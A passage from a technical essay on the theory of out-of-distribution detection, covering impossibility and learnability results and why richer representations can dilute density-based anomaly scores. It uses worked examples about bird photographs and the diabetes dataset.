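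One might reply that nobody chooses coordinates at random. DN2 works because a pretrained network gives similar objects similar representations, and a scrambled version of those representations would be useless. A practitioner can reasonably reject Le Lan and Dinh's starting principle that, with unlimited data, the verdict on an input should not depend on how one describes it. But then the choice of representation acts as a prior about which differences matter. Le Lan and Dinh draw much the same conclusion and ask designers to state such assumptions openly.

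Specifying how anomalies are distributed removes the dependence on the description, because inputs can then be scored by the likelihood ratio. A change of coordinates divides $p(x\mid\text{anomaly})$ and $p(x\mid\text{normal})$ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Strictly, the problem with coordinates arises only for continuous inputs. Digital images and text are discrete, so the arbitrary choice for them is which inputs to count as distinct, much like the choice of cells for the bird photographs.

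Counting every possible property equally does not give a neutral description either, because it makes any two distinct objects equally similar. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved this in the 1960s and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling. If belonging to any given group of birds counts as a property, four birds have 16 possible properties between them, and any two of the birds share exactly four. By this count, an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Some pairs of birds can be more alike than others only if some properties count for more than others.

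### Do anomalies and normal data overlap?

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general counterpart of the 100-cell result. For any scoring rule, apart from some degenerate cases, there are anomaly distributions that it detects no better than chance, even if the designer knows the normal distribution exactly. A score reduces a complicated input to a single number, so many different inputs share the same score. Moving probability between inputs with equal scores turns the normal distribution into an anomaly distribution that the rule can't detect. This changes the distribution of inputs without changing the distribution of scores, so the true positive rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold.

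In one of their examples, normal inputs form a round cloud of points in a plane, whose density depends only on distance from the centre. The anomalies all lie on one diagonal line, at the same range of distances as the normal points. A plot of a hundred anomalies would make the line obvious, but density scoring considers one point at a time and has an AUROC of 50%. The theorem guarantees that every rule has such blind spots. Whether the anomalies in them matter depends on the application.

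Glow's failure to flag house numbers seemed to be a blind spot that mattered, so researchers tried to fix density scoring. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. In a bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away, so an input at the centre would be very unusual. The test detected house numbers and several other difficult cases, but by design it misses anomalies whose densities are typical of normal data.

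Zhang and colleagues consider this repair arbitrary. Suppose a normal input is a string of 100 digits, each with a 75% chance of being 1 and otherwise 0. The typicality test accepts strings with about 75 ones and flags the string of 100 ones, although that string is about 850 billion times more probable than any particular string with 75. If the test instead accepted the string of 100 ones and flagged one of the strings with 75, the accepted set would be the same size and slightly more probable.

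Their simpler explanation is that Glow's density estimate is wrong. A true sample of CIFAR-10 pictures would never include a house number, so the true density there is zero. The error could be tiny by the usual measure of a generative model, its average log-probability on normal images. Suppose there are a million equally probable normal images and 10,000 house numbers that should have probability zero. A model that moves 1% of its total probability evenly to the house numbers gives each of them a higher probability than any normal image, but its average log-probability on normal images drops only from −13.816 to −13.826.

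Zhang and colleagues tested a generative model trained on pictures of clothing. When handwritten digits were the anomalies, density scoring had an AUROC of 9.7%. Retraining the model to lower the density it assigned to the digits raised this to 100%, with little loss in its fit to clothing. So the model could represent a suitable density, but it learned one only when trained on the anomalies themselves.

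Much of the earlier difficulty disappears if anomalies never occur where normal data do. The two distributions then have disjoint supports, where a distribution's support is the region in which its inputs can occur. No change of coordinates can move an input from outside the normal support to inside it. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou et al., 2025) redefines OOD detection as the task of finding the normal support, because detection against arbitrary anomalies has no best solution. The ideal detector for this task flags everything outside the normal support and nothing else.

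Le Lan and Dinh doubt that supports are disjoint in practice, since even slight random noise in the pixels gives every image some positive density. Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption of disjoint supports can't be tested. It seems reasonable for house numbers among pictures of dogs and ships, but much less plausible for a bird whose beak is at the long end of its species' range, or for a fraudulent payment designed to look ordinary.

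### What normal examples can teach

Even with disjoint supports, a designer must learn where the normal support ends from a finite number of normal examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible. They consider a collection of pairs, each consisting of a normal distribution and an anomaly distribution, and ask whether a single learning method could handle them all when given only normal examples. The method succeeds if its error approaches that of the best available detector as examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every pair.

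If the collection contains every possible pair, no method succeeds, because in some pairs the normal data and the anomalies overlap. Suppose that 10% of normal photographs and all anomalies fall in the same region. If half of incoming photographs are anomalies, flagging the region misclassifies 5% of all photographs and not flagging it misclassifies 50%. If only 1% are anomalies, flagging misclassifies 9.9% and not flagging misclassifies 1%. The right decision depends on how common anomalies are, which normal examples can't reveal. AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for it. Different types of anomaly can overlap with different parts of the normal data, and then no single ranking is best against all of them.

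Fang and colleagues next restrict the collection to pairs with disjoint supports, but the result is still negative for most realistic families of detectors. It applies to families with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can divide in every possible way. For example, detectors that flag all beaks longer than some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because they can flag or accept any single bird, but no threshold flags only the bird with the shorter beak in a pair. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees that enough labelled examples will lead to a nearly optimal classifier. Fang and colleagues prove that it gives no such guarantee for OOD detection, and they conclude that nobody should expect an algorithm that works in every case.

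The positive results need strong conditions. One result assumes that the number of possible inputs is finite and that the family of detectors contains nearly every conceivable one. Then it eventually works to flag every input that has not yet appeared among the normal examples. This crude method raises many false alarms until the examples include most of the normal inputs that occur, which would take impractically long for photographs. Another result applies when the normal distribution must be one of a finite list. Detection is then learnable only if, for each distribution on the list, one detector is close to optimal against every anomaly distribution that might accompany it, which directly restricts the anomalies.

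Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two standards of learnability. Under uniform learnability, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a given accuracy, whichever pair is the real one. Under non-uniform learnability, the number can depend on the pair, and the method may keep collecting examples until it has enough. They also let the method output any detector, so the limits they find come only from the collection of pairs.

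Their no-free-lunch theorem rules out uniform learnability when the collection meets two conditions:

- **Infinite VC dimension.** Here the term applies to pairs. There are arbitrarily large sets of inputs for which every division into normal and anomalous inputs matches some pair in the collection. The designer's assumptions therefore leave completely open which members of such a set are normal.
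- **Closure under mass shifting.** If a pair is in the collection, so is every other pair with the same two supports. The assumptions may restrict where normal inputs and anomalies occur, but not how often they occur in each place.

The argument is similar to the coin-toss argument for supervised learning, except that each toss now decides whether an input is normal or anomalous. The first condition allows any outcome of the tosses, and the second allows nearly all the probability to fall on the inputs in question.

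Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that disjoint supports are not enough even for non-uniform learnability. Their proof uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose the anomaly always takes one exact value, and normal inputs are spread over a huge number of other values in the interval. After any number of normal examples, the anomaly could still be almost any of the unseen values. Flagging more of these to be safe raises false alarms in the same proportion, as with the 100 cells. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs are anomalies, no method can guarantee an error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all pairs with disjoint supports. With 10% anomalies, that limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that never flags anything. This family of detectors has a VC dimension of 1, so the result also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC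 dimension is enough whenever some detector in the family makes no errors.

### Assumptions that are enough

With further assumptions, Garov and Chaudhuri obtain positive results, and their methods look a good deal like practical detectors.

Suppose first that every anomaly is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible normal input. A detector can then accept everything within $\tau$ of a normal training example and flag the rest. It never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples cover more of the normal support. This is essentially nearest-neighbour scoring with a fixed threshold. It achieves non-uniform learnability, and also uniform learnability if the designer knows a limit on how far apart two normal inputs can be. The assumption suits far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers among animals. It suits a new breed of dog less well, because the new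 breed may well be closer to a known breed than some members of that breed are to each other. The gap also depends on the representation, so a $\tau$ that works in one representation may not work in another.

The next assumption requires the densities to be smooth, specifically Hölder continuous, instead of requiring a gap between the supports. The supports must still be disjoint, but they may touch. A density $p$ is Hölder continuous if $|p(x)-p(y)| \le C\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$ for some constants $C$ and $\gamma$, so nearby inputs have similar densities. The designer has to know both constants in advance.

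If the anomalies have a smooth density, it is zero at every normal input and can rise only gradually from there. Few anomalies then lie very close to normal data, so the detector only needs to accept small regions around the normal examples. The smoothness assumption excludes anomalies concentrated on a single value, like those in the impossibility proof. If instead the normal data have a smooth density, it must fall gradually to zero before it reaches any anomaly, so the detector can estimate the density and accept inputs where it is high enough. Density scoring is provably correct in this case, but only because the designer has assumed that anomalies never occur where normal inputs do. As with the gap, uniform learnability also requires a limit on the extent of the normal data.

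The third assumption is that the normal support is convex, so any point on the straight line between two normal inputs is also normal. The detector accepts everything in the convex hull of its examples, which in two dimensions is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. It therefore misses anomalies that lie between groups of normal inputs, such as a bird halfway between a sparrow and a swan when the normal data contain both.

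In two or more dimensions, convexity and disjoint supports are not enough to guarantee learnability. Suppose nearly all normal inputs lie exactly on a circle and a few lie inside it. The convex hull of any finite number of examples is a polygon that misses almost all of the circle, so a detector that flags everything outside the hull raises a false alarm on nearly every new normal input. Requiring the normal data to have a density excludes this case, because a distribution with a density puts no probability on an infinitely thin line. The problem then becomes non-uniformly learnable. Uniform learnability remains impossible, since the normal inputs could still be concentrated in an extremely thin ring.

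A related theory covers learning any category from positive examples alone. Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that it may be reasonable to discuss the attributes of elephants but not those of non-elephants. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the known condition for this kind of learning. The designer starts with a family of candidate regions, one of which is the true normal region. A fixed number of examples is enough to learn that region exactly when the intersections of finitely many candidates form a family with finite VC dimension.

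For example, suppose the normal region is a rectangle on a chart of beak length against wing length, with sides parallel to the axes. Intersections of such rectangles are also rectangles, which have a finite VC dimension, and the learner can safely accept the smallest rectangle that contains all its examples. Now suppose the region is everything on one side of a straight line. This is easy to learn from labelled examples, but the intersections include polygons with any number of sides, so their VC dimension is infinite. If the normal examples lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any unseen point on the circle from all of them, so any such point could be an anomaly. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the conditions are stricter still for a learner whose answer must belong to the original family.

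A deployed detector also receives a stream of unlabelled inputs, some of which may be anomalies, and one might hope that these would supply the missing information. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on that hope for detectors that use new inputs to adjust their thresholds. Suppose a recent batch contains more high-scoring inputs than before. Either anomalies have arrived that look exactly like the most unusual normal inputs, or the normal data have changed and now contain more unusual examples. The batch looks the same in both cases. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ in the second case, the detector must raise its threshold. If anomalies make up a share $\pi$ of the batch in the first case, the guarantee limits its true positive rate to

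$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 5% and anomalies making up 10% of the batch, the limit is about 34%. If the normal data were known not to have changed, a detector could keep its old threshold and catch all of these anomalies at the same false positive rate.

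## Why can a richer representation make detection worse?

The impossibility results above hold for a fixed representation of the inputs. A larger model usually changes that representation by encoding more attributes. Reiss and colleagues built a small mathematical model of how this affects density scoring. A detector that adds up deviations over many attributes also adds up the ordinary variation in all of them, which can hide a large deviation in one.

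### The model

Suppose a representation lists $d$ attributes of each bird photograph, such as beak length, wing colour and background brightness, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over normal photographs. We assume the attributes are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), so normal photographs follow the distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. Anomalous photographs follow the same distribution, except that their mean beak length is $\Delta$. The detector knows the distribution of normal photographs exactly, so nothing that follows depends on a shortage of normal data.

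The density of a photograph $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ among normal photographs is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\, e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2}, \qquad \lVert x\rVert^2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2 .$$

The density falls as the squared norm $\lVert x\rVert^2$ rises, so density scoring flags photographs with a large squared norm. The Mahalanobis distance gives the same score here because the mean is zero and the attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

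For a normal photograph, each $x_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared norm therefore has mean $d$ and variance $2d$, and its distribution is close to a bell curve for large $d$. The designer sets the threshold at $d + y\sqrt{2d}$, which is $y$ standard deviations above the mean. The false positive rate is then about $1-\Phi(y)$ regardless of $d$, where $\Phi(y)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $y$. A rate of 5% requires $y = 1.645$.

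For an anomaly, the long beak raises the mean to $d + \Delta^2$ and the variance to $2d + 4\Delta^2$. (The printed proof gives the mean as $2d + \Delta^2$ at one point, but the calculation that follows uses the correct value.) The true positive rate is the share of anomalies above the threshold:

$$\mathrm{TPR} \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{y\sqrt{2d} - \Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d + 4\Delta^2}}\right) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(y - \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\right).$$

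The second step drops $4\Delta^2$, which is negligible next to $2d$ when there are many attributes. The anomaly thus has the same effect as lowering the threshold by $\Delta^2/\sqrt{2d}$ standard deviations. When that amount is small, the extra share of photographs above the threshold is roughly the amount multiplied by the height of the bell curve at $y$, which is $e^{-y^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. This gives the theorem's formula:

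$$\mathrm{TPR} \approx \mathrm{FPR} + \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{4\pi d}}\, e^{-y^2/2}.$$

The second term is the detector's entire advantage over flagging photographs at random. If $\Delta$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, this advantage shrinks toward zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

The table shows how this works at a 5% false positive rate for beaks that are on average three standard deviations too long ($\Delta = 3$). The exact rates are calculated from the true distribution of the squared norm instead of the bell-curve approximation.

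| Attributes, $d$ | Squared norm of normal photographs (mean ± standard deviation) | Average added by the long beak | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ± 1.4 | 9 | 85% |
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 9 | 49% |
| 100 | 100 ± 14 | 9 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 ± 45 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 ± 141 | 9 | 5.7% |

The beak adds 9 units every time, but the ordinary spread of the total grows from 1.4 to 141. The AUROC falls from 97% with one attribute to 67% with 100 and 56% with 1,000. The short formula slightly underestimates detection for moderate $d$ (11.6% at 100 attributes and 7.1% at 1,000), but its trend is right.

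The same trade-off occurs in hypothesis testing. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) explains that a test that allows for too many kinds of deviation fluctuates more by chance on normal data, so a real signal must be larger to stand out. Irrelevant attributes in the input data also hurt detection. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the AUROC of unsupervised detectors fell by up to about 10% when irrelevant additions increased the number of columns in a table by half.

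### Hoshen's principle

Hoshen generalized this result, using the long-beaked birds as the example. Suppose a perfect foundation model could produce any representation the designer asked for. The best one would contain only beak length. But the designer does not know that the anomalies will be long beaks, and so asks for many attributes, hoping to include the right one.

Under the no-free-lunch principle, a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, even though nobody has specified which attribute is anomalous. Hoshen derives a corollary: "There is no one foundation model representation that fits all anomaly detection tasks."

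Reiss and colleagues compare the two requirements to the trade-off between bias and variance in statistics. A detector can't find a long beak if the representation omits beak length, and the beak gets lost if the representation includes a thousand other attributes. Reiss and colleagues conclude that detection needs guidance, because a designer can't know when to stop adding attributes without information about the anomalies. They also tested this on real image models.

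The theorem makes four assumptions that a larger model might not satisfy: the anomaly stays the same size as attributes are added, the added attributes are irrelevant, they vary independently, and the detector scores the total. The paper acknowledges that real data are more complicated than its Gaussian model, but expects the principle to hold anyway. It leaves out methods that don't estimate density, such as autoencoders, which flag images they reconstruct badly.

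### When richer features still help

The formula depends on $\Delta$ and $d$ only through the ratio $\Delta^2/\sqrt d$. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, give the corresponding result for a squared-norm test in a more general setting. The test becomes useless if this ratio tends to zero and almost perfect if it tends to infinity. The theorem of Reiss and colleagues covers the case in which $d$ grows and $\Delta$ does not, but $\Delta$ can also grow, in two ways.

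A better model may measure the relevant attribute more accurately. Suppose normal beaks have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the anomalous ones are 5 cm longer on average. A small model estimates beak length from a photograph with a typical error of 3 cm. Its estimates for normal birds have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+3^2} \approx 3.2$ cm, so $\Delta$ is $5/3.2 \approx 1.6$. A larger model has an error of 0.5 cm, which makes $\Delta$ about 4.5. Even if the larger model encodes 1,000 attributes and the small one only 100, the ratio $\Delta^2/\sqrt d$ rises from 0.25 to 0.63. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of anomalies caught rises from about 7% to about 12%.

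This kind of improvement can raise $\Delta$ only to 5, because normal beaks vary by 1 cm even when the model measures them perfectly. The number of attributes, however, can grow without limit, and once the model measures beak length well enough, each further irrelevant attribute only adds variation. Under these assumptions, performance rises with scale, peaks and then declines, and where it peaks depends on how hard the relevant attribute is to measure.

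The anomaly may also affect many attributes at once. A photograph of a squirrel among photographs of birds, for example, shows an animal with a different shape, texture, colouring and posture. Suppose a tenth of the attributes shift by half a standard deviation each, however many attributes the model encodes. The total squared shift is then $\Delta^2 = 0.1\,d \times 0.5^2 = 0.025\,d$, and the ratio is $0.025\sqrt d$, which grows with the number of attributes. The detector catches about 7% of these anomalies with 100 attributes and about 54% with 10,000.

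So the same upgrade can make a squirrel easier to detect and a long beak harder to detect. This would explain why scores on tests with new object classes rose steadily as models improved, if a change of class really does affect a constant share of what the models encode. The theorem is still correct about the long beak, but whether a larger model is worse for most of the anomalies people care about depends on how many of them are confined to a few attributes.

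### What counts as an attribute?

The $d$ in the theorem is the number of independent attributes, which need not grow with a model's parameter count. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen compared ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, all of which represent an image as 2,048 numbers, so the deeper networks could be better detectors without having a larger $d$.

Even the length of the representation can mislead, because its variance may be concentrated in a few directions. One measure of this is the participation ratio, which Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, calculated for seven image networks. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along the uncorrelated directions of the representation, the ratio is

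$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}.$$

If all the variances are equal, the participation ratio is $d$. If one direction has nearly all the variance, it is close to 1.

How much this matters depends on whether the detector corrects for the differences in variance. Suppose a representation has 1,000 directions, ten with a variance of 1 and 990 with a variance of 0.001, which gives it a participation ratio of about 12. The table compares two scores at a 5% false positive rate, for anomalies that deviate by three standard deviations in a single direction.

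| Score | Anomaly in one of the 10 strong directions | Anomaly in one of the 990 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain squared distance from the mean | 49% | 5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The plain distance works as if there were only ten attributes. It catches as many anomalies in those ten as the detector with $d = 10$ and ignores the rest. The Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same variance, so all 1,000 count equally and each gets a small share of the detector's sensitivity. Neither score is better in general. The plain distance relies on an unstated prior that important deviations occur in the directions where normal data vary most. A large representation can therefore avoid the theorem's penalty, but only for anomalies that fit this prior.

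### Scores other than the squared norm

A detector could also use only the largest deviation, flagging a photograph if $\max_i |x_i|$ exceeds a threshold, instead of combining all attributes in the squared norm.

Suppose the deviation is larger, $\Delta = 5$, among 10,000 attributes. The squared norm of normal photographs is 10,000 ± 141 and the beak adds 25, so at a 5% false positive rate a detector that uses the squared norm catches about 7% of the anomalies. A detector that uses the largest coordinate needs a threshold of 4.56 standard deviations, so that at least one of a normal photograph's 10,000 attributes exceeds it only 5% of the time. An anomalous beak averages 5 and exceeds this threshold about 67% of the time. Chance deviations in other attributes raise the detection rate to 69%.

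Both cases use the same representation and normal data, so the $1/\sqrt d$ rate comes from the choice of score. The next table gives the shift at which each score catches half of the anomalies when only one attribute is affected.

| Attributes, $d$ | Shift needed by the squared norm | Shift needed by the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 48.2 | 5.4 |

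The shifts in the first column grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, because $\Delta^2$ must grow like $\sqrt d$. Those in the second grow roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, which is about the size of the largest chance deviation among $d$ independent bell-shaped variables and increases very slowly. Going from 100 attributes to a million raises the shift needed by the squared norm almost tenfold, but raises the shift needed by the largest coordinate by less than 60%.

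Statisticians worked out these rates well before anyone applied them to neural networks. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) studied how to detect shifts in a small, unknown fraction of many independent measurements. One of their examples is a covert radio transmission that slightly raises the power at a few frequencies unknown to the listener. They proved that Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling evidence, cannot reliably detect such signals when the affected fraction is small enough and each shift is no larger than $\sqrt{2\log d}$. Pooling fails for the same reason as in the model of Reiss and colleagues.

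But the squared norm can be the better score when a shift is spread over many attributes. If a shift with a total length of 20 is spread evenly over all 10,000 attributes, each moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. The squared norm catches 87% of these anomalies, and the largest coordinate catches 7%. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) also notes that pooled tests are typically much more powerful when many measurements have shifted.

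According to Arias-Castro and colleagues, when the affected attributes all shift by similar amounts, the best choice depends on how many there are. Pooling is close to optimal if there are at least about $\sqrt d$, or 100 out of 10,000. Using the largest coordinate is close to optimal if there are at most about $d^{1/4}$, or 10 out of 10,000. These thresholds apply as $d$ becomes very large, so they are only a rough guide for any real detector.

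Between those limits, a third score, called higher criticism, does better than either of the other two. It counts the unusual attributes and compares the total with the number expected by chance. Suppose a normal attribute exceeds some level 1% of the time. Of 10,000 attributes, about 100 should exceed that level by chance. If 150 do, the excess is about five standard deviations, even if none of the 150 is remarkable on its own. The full method repeats the comparison at many levels and keeps the largest excess. Donoho and Jin proved that, in the limit of many measurements, it detects sparse shifts wherever the best possible test would. It doesn't require knowing how many attributes have shifted or how far.

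Higher criticism seems to answer Reiss and colleagues almost completely if each coordinate corresponds to a property in which anomalies occur, because a detector that used it would lose only a little power with each extra attribute. The largest coordinate relies on the same assumption, but the squared norm doesn't. Reiss and colleagues put the shift on the first axis because the normal data look the same from every direction, so the squared norm gives the same result wherever the shift points. The direction matters a great deal for the largest coordinate. If the same shift of length 5 is spread evenly over all 10,000 axes, the largest coordinate catches barely more than the 5% it would catch by chance, while the squared norm still catches 7%.

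Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that when only the total size of the shift is known, no test improves on the squared norm in the worst case. No detector can therefore guarantee catching more than about 7% of anomalies in every possible direction when the shift has length 5 in 10,000 dimensions. This result supports the no-free-lunch principle better than the original theorem does, because it covers every possible score. With a prior about direction, a designer who doesn't know which attribute will be anomalous can still do well if the representation keeps the candidate attributes on separate axes.

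Ordinary networks have no particular reason to do this, so a single number in a ResNet's representation may depend on beak length, lighting and background together. A sparse autoencoder is one way to look for better axes. It is a second network trained to rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. Shin and Kim, who use such a dictionary, warn that researchers still dispute whether the features match human concepts, especially for images, and that training with a different random seed often produces a substantially different dictionary.

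### What a prior is worth

A designer may have partial information about which attribute is relevant, and can use the likelihood ratio to calculate how much that information helps.

If the designer knew that attribute $j$ would be the anomalous one, with a shift of $\Delta$, the best score would be the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell_j(x) = \Delta x_j - \tfrac12\Delta^2 .$$

It averages $+\Delta^2/2$ for anomalies of that type and $-\Delta^2/2$ for normal photographs. Without this knowledge, the designer can give each type of anomaly a weight $w_j$, with weights that add up to 1, and average the likelihood ratios:

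$$M(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\, e^{\ell_j(x)} .$$

All the terms are positive, so $M(x)$ is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log M(x) \;\ge\; \ell_j(x) - \log\frac{1}{w_j} .$$

The mixture's score is therefore at most $\log(1/w_j)$ below the fully informed score, for any photograph and whichever type is the real one. Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, uses the same one-line proof to show that a mixture of codes compresses data almost as well as the best code in it.

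With equal weights on 10,000 attributes, not knowing which one shifted subtracts $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ units from the evidence. A shift of $\Delta = 5$ provides $25/2 = 12.5$ units on average, which leaves 3.3. In general, some evidence is left when $\Delta^2/2 > \log d$, or $\Delta > \sqrt{2\log d}$. This penalty therefore gives the same rate as the largest coordinate.

Suppose the ornithologist says that long beaks are the most likely anomaly. The designer puts half the weight on beak length and divides the other half among the remaining 9,999 attributes. If she is right, the penalty falls by 8.5, from 9.2 to $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. If she is wrong, it rises by only 0.7, to 9.9.

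A detector can also make the same hedge by dividing up its false alarms. In the next table, each detector has a 5% false positive rate, $d$ is 10,000 and $\Delta$ is 5. The second detector allots half of its false alarms to unusual beaks and half to whichever other attribute is most unusual.

| Detector | Anomalies caught if the beak is unusual | Anomalies caught if another attribute is unusual |
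|---|---|---|
| Beak length only | 99.9% | 5% |
| Half of the false alarms for the beak, half for the rest | 99.7% | 63% |
| Largest coordinate, all attributes equal | 69% | 69% |
| Squared norm | 7% | 7% |

The first detector follows Hoshen's principle exactly, and it fails if the guess is wrong. The second violates the principle by using all 10,000 attributes, but it loses almost nothing when the beak is the anomaly. A detector therefore does not need to choose the smallest sufficient set of attributes if it can weight them separately.

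Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, extend the calculation to anomalies that affect several attributes. Their own application is medical trials that test one drug on several diseases without knowing how many will respond. The price for a given combination has two parts, one for how many members it has and one for which they are:

$$\log\frac1{w} = \log\frac{1}{\beta_l} + \log\binom{d}{l},$$

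where $\beta_l$ is the weight on combinations of exactly $l$ members. If two of 10,000 attributes are unusual, there are about 50 million possible pairs, so the second part is 17.7. With $\beta_2 = 1/2$ the total price is 18.4. Two shifts of 5 provide 25 units of evidence on average, so the detector can still afford it.

Dubey and Huo show that giving the true combination zero weight can slow the growth of evidence by a constant factor, so the loss increases as more data come in. A small positive weight causes only a fixed loss, so the safest prior gives at least a little weight to every type of anomaly that might occur.

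Hoshen argues that this can't be done in general, because there are infinitely many attributes. Equal weights do fail for an infinite list, but unequal ones work. Grünwald describes a code that uses $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits for the $k$-th item on an infinite list. The thousandth attribute then takes about 21 bits, or 14.5 of the units used above, and a shift of about 5.4 standard deviations is enough to offset that. But somebody has to put the attributes in order, and a shift of any given size is too small to offset the code length of attributes far enough down the list. The no-free-lunch principle therefore still holds for an infinite list, in the sense that the weights must add up to 1, so more sensitivity to some anomalies means less to others.

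The calculation generously assumes that the designer can write down a likelihood ratio for every type of anomaly. In the example, this requires knowing the size and direction of the shift and a coordinate that isolates the attribute. That is reasonable for "an unusually long beak" if the model measures beaks, but nobody can list every type of anomaly covered by "anything an ornithologist would find interesting."

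### One representation, read in different ways

Hoshen's corollary is about representations, but it rests on a theorem about a representation combined with a fixed score. A single foundation model could encode 10,000 attributes and still serve many tasks, if each user scored only the attributes relevant to their task. The ornithologist would use beak length, and a photographer checking for faulty equipment would use brightness and sharpness. The theorem doesn't imply that the model's other attributes would make detection worse for either of them.

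Shin and Kim tested something close to this. They left seven image networks unchanged and, for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, selected the 16 sparse autoencoder features that were most active for that class. For a new image, they measured the Mahalanobis distance using only the 16 feature directions of the class the network predicted. They then added this distance, with a weight of one half, to the score of an existing detector. The near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks.

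The important comparison is with 16 directions chosen at random. The table shows the near-OOD AUROC when the existing detector is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance over the whole representation.

| Network | Existing detector alone | With 16 random directions | With the 16 selected directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.9% | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 78.2% |
| Swin-T | 78.9% | 78.5% | 80.9% |

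The model of Reiss and colleagues predicts that keeping random directions won't help. ViT-B/16 represents an image with 768 numbers. Sixteen random directions retain on average only 1/48 of the squared shift, while the spread of the squared norm falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{48}$, so the ratio $\Delta^2/\sqrt d$ becomes about seven times smaller. A smaller representation is better only if someone chooses what to keep, and in this experiment that choice relied on labelled examples of 1,000 classes.

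The gains are modest, between 1.3 and 3.5 points in the table, so scoring too many directions at once can't be the main reason near-OOD detection is hard for these networks. Either the 16 directions are still the wrong ones, or the networks don't encode the relevant differences clearly enough. Adding the new score also lowered the far-OOD AUROC for some of the strongest detectors, by about one point at most when averaged over the far-OOD datasets for these three networks. One would expect such a drop when sensitivity shifts from one kind of deviation to another.

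Different anomalies can also be easiest to detect in different parts of a network. A network processes an image in successive layers, and most detectors use only the last. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of a single image network and scored new images at each layer. The last layer was best at detecting new kinds of object and artistic renderings of familiar ones. Earlier layers were better at detecting close-up textures and images corrupted by effects such as noise or blur. A detector for faulty cameras should therefore use an earlier layer than a detector for new species, although both can use the same frozen model.

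Karmacharya and colleagues averaged the scores over all the selected layers instead of choosing a layer for each task. The average did better than the last layer alone on every dataset they tried, so combining layers can help even when the anomaly isn't known in advance. Averaging is itself a prior, though, because it gives each selected layer equal weight. A user who knew that the anomalies would be blurred photographs could give the earlier layers more weight.

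## Is the loss of sensitivity visible in real representations?

The theorem assumes independent attributes with bell-shaped distributions, and no real representation fits this exactly. Reiss and colleagues therefore also looked for the loss of sensitivity in medical records and photographs. Their networks were small even for 2023, but a later group ran similar tests on newer ones.

### Eight measurements of diabetes

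The Pima dataset lists eight measurements for each patient, such as glucose level, insulin, age and number of pregnancies. Reiss and colleagues fitted a nearest-neighbour detector to healthy patients only and checked how well it picked out patients with diabetes. They added the measurements one at a time, from most to least relevant. The AUROC rose until the detector had four measurements, fell with each further one, and was lowest with all eight.

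Adding the last four measurements removed no information, so a detector that could ignore them would have done as well with eight as with four. But ranking the measurements by relevance requires knowing something about diabetes, and a designer with only healthy patients' records couldn't have known when to stop adding measurements.

The ranking also makes the expected result more likely, because it puts the least useful measurements last. In a random order, an important measurement might be added sixth and raise the score. So the experiment shows that surplus attributes can hurt a real detector, but not how often adding attributes does so.

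### Cars and faces

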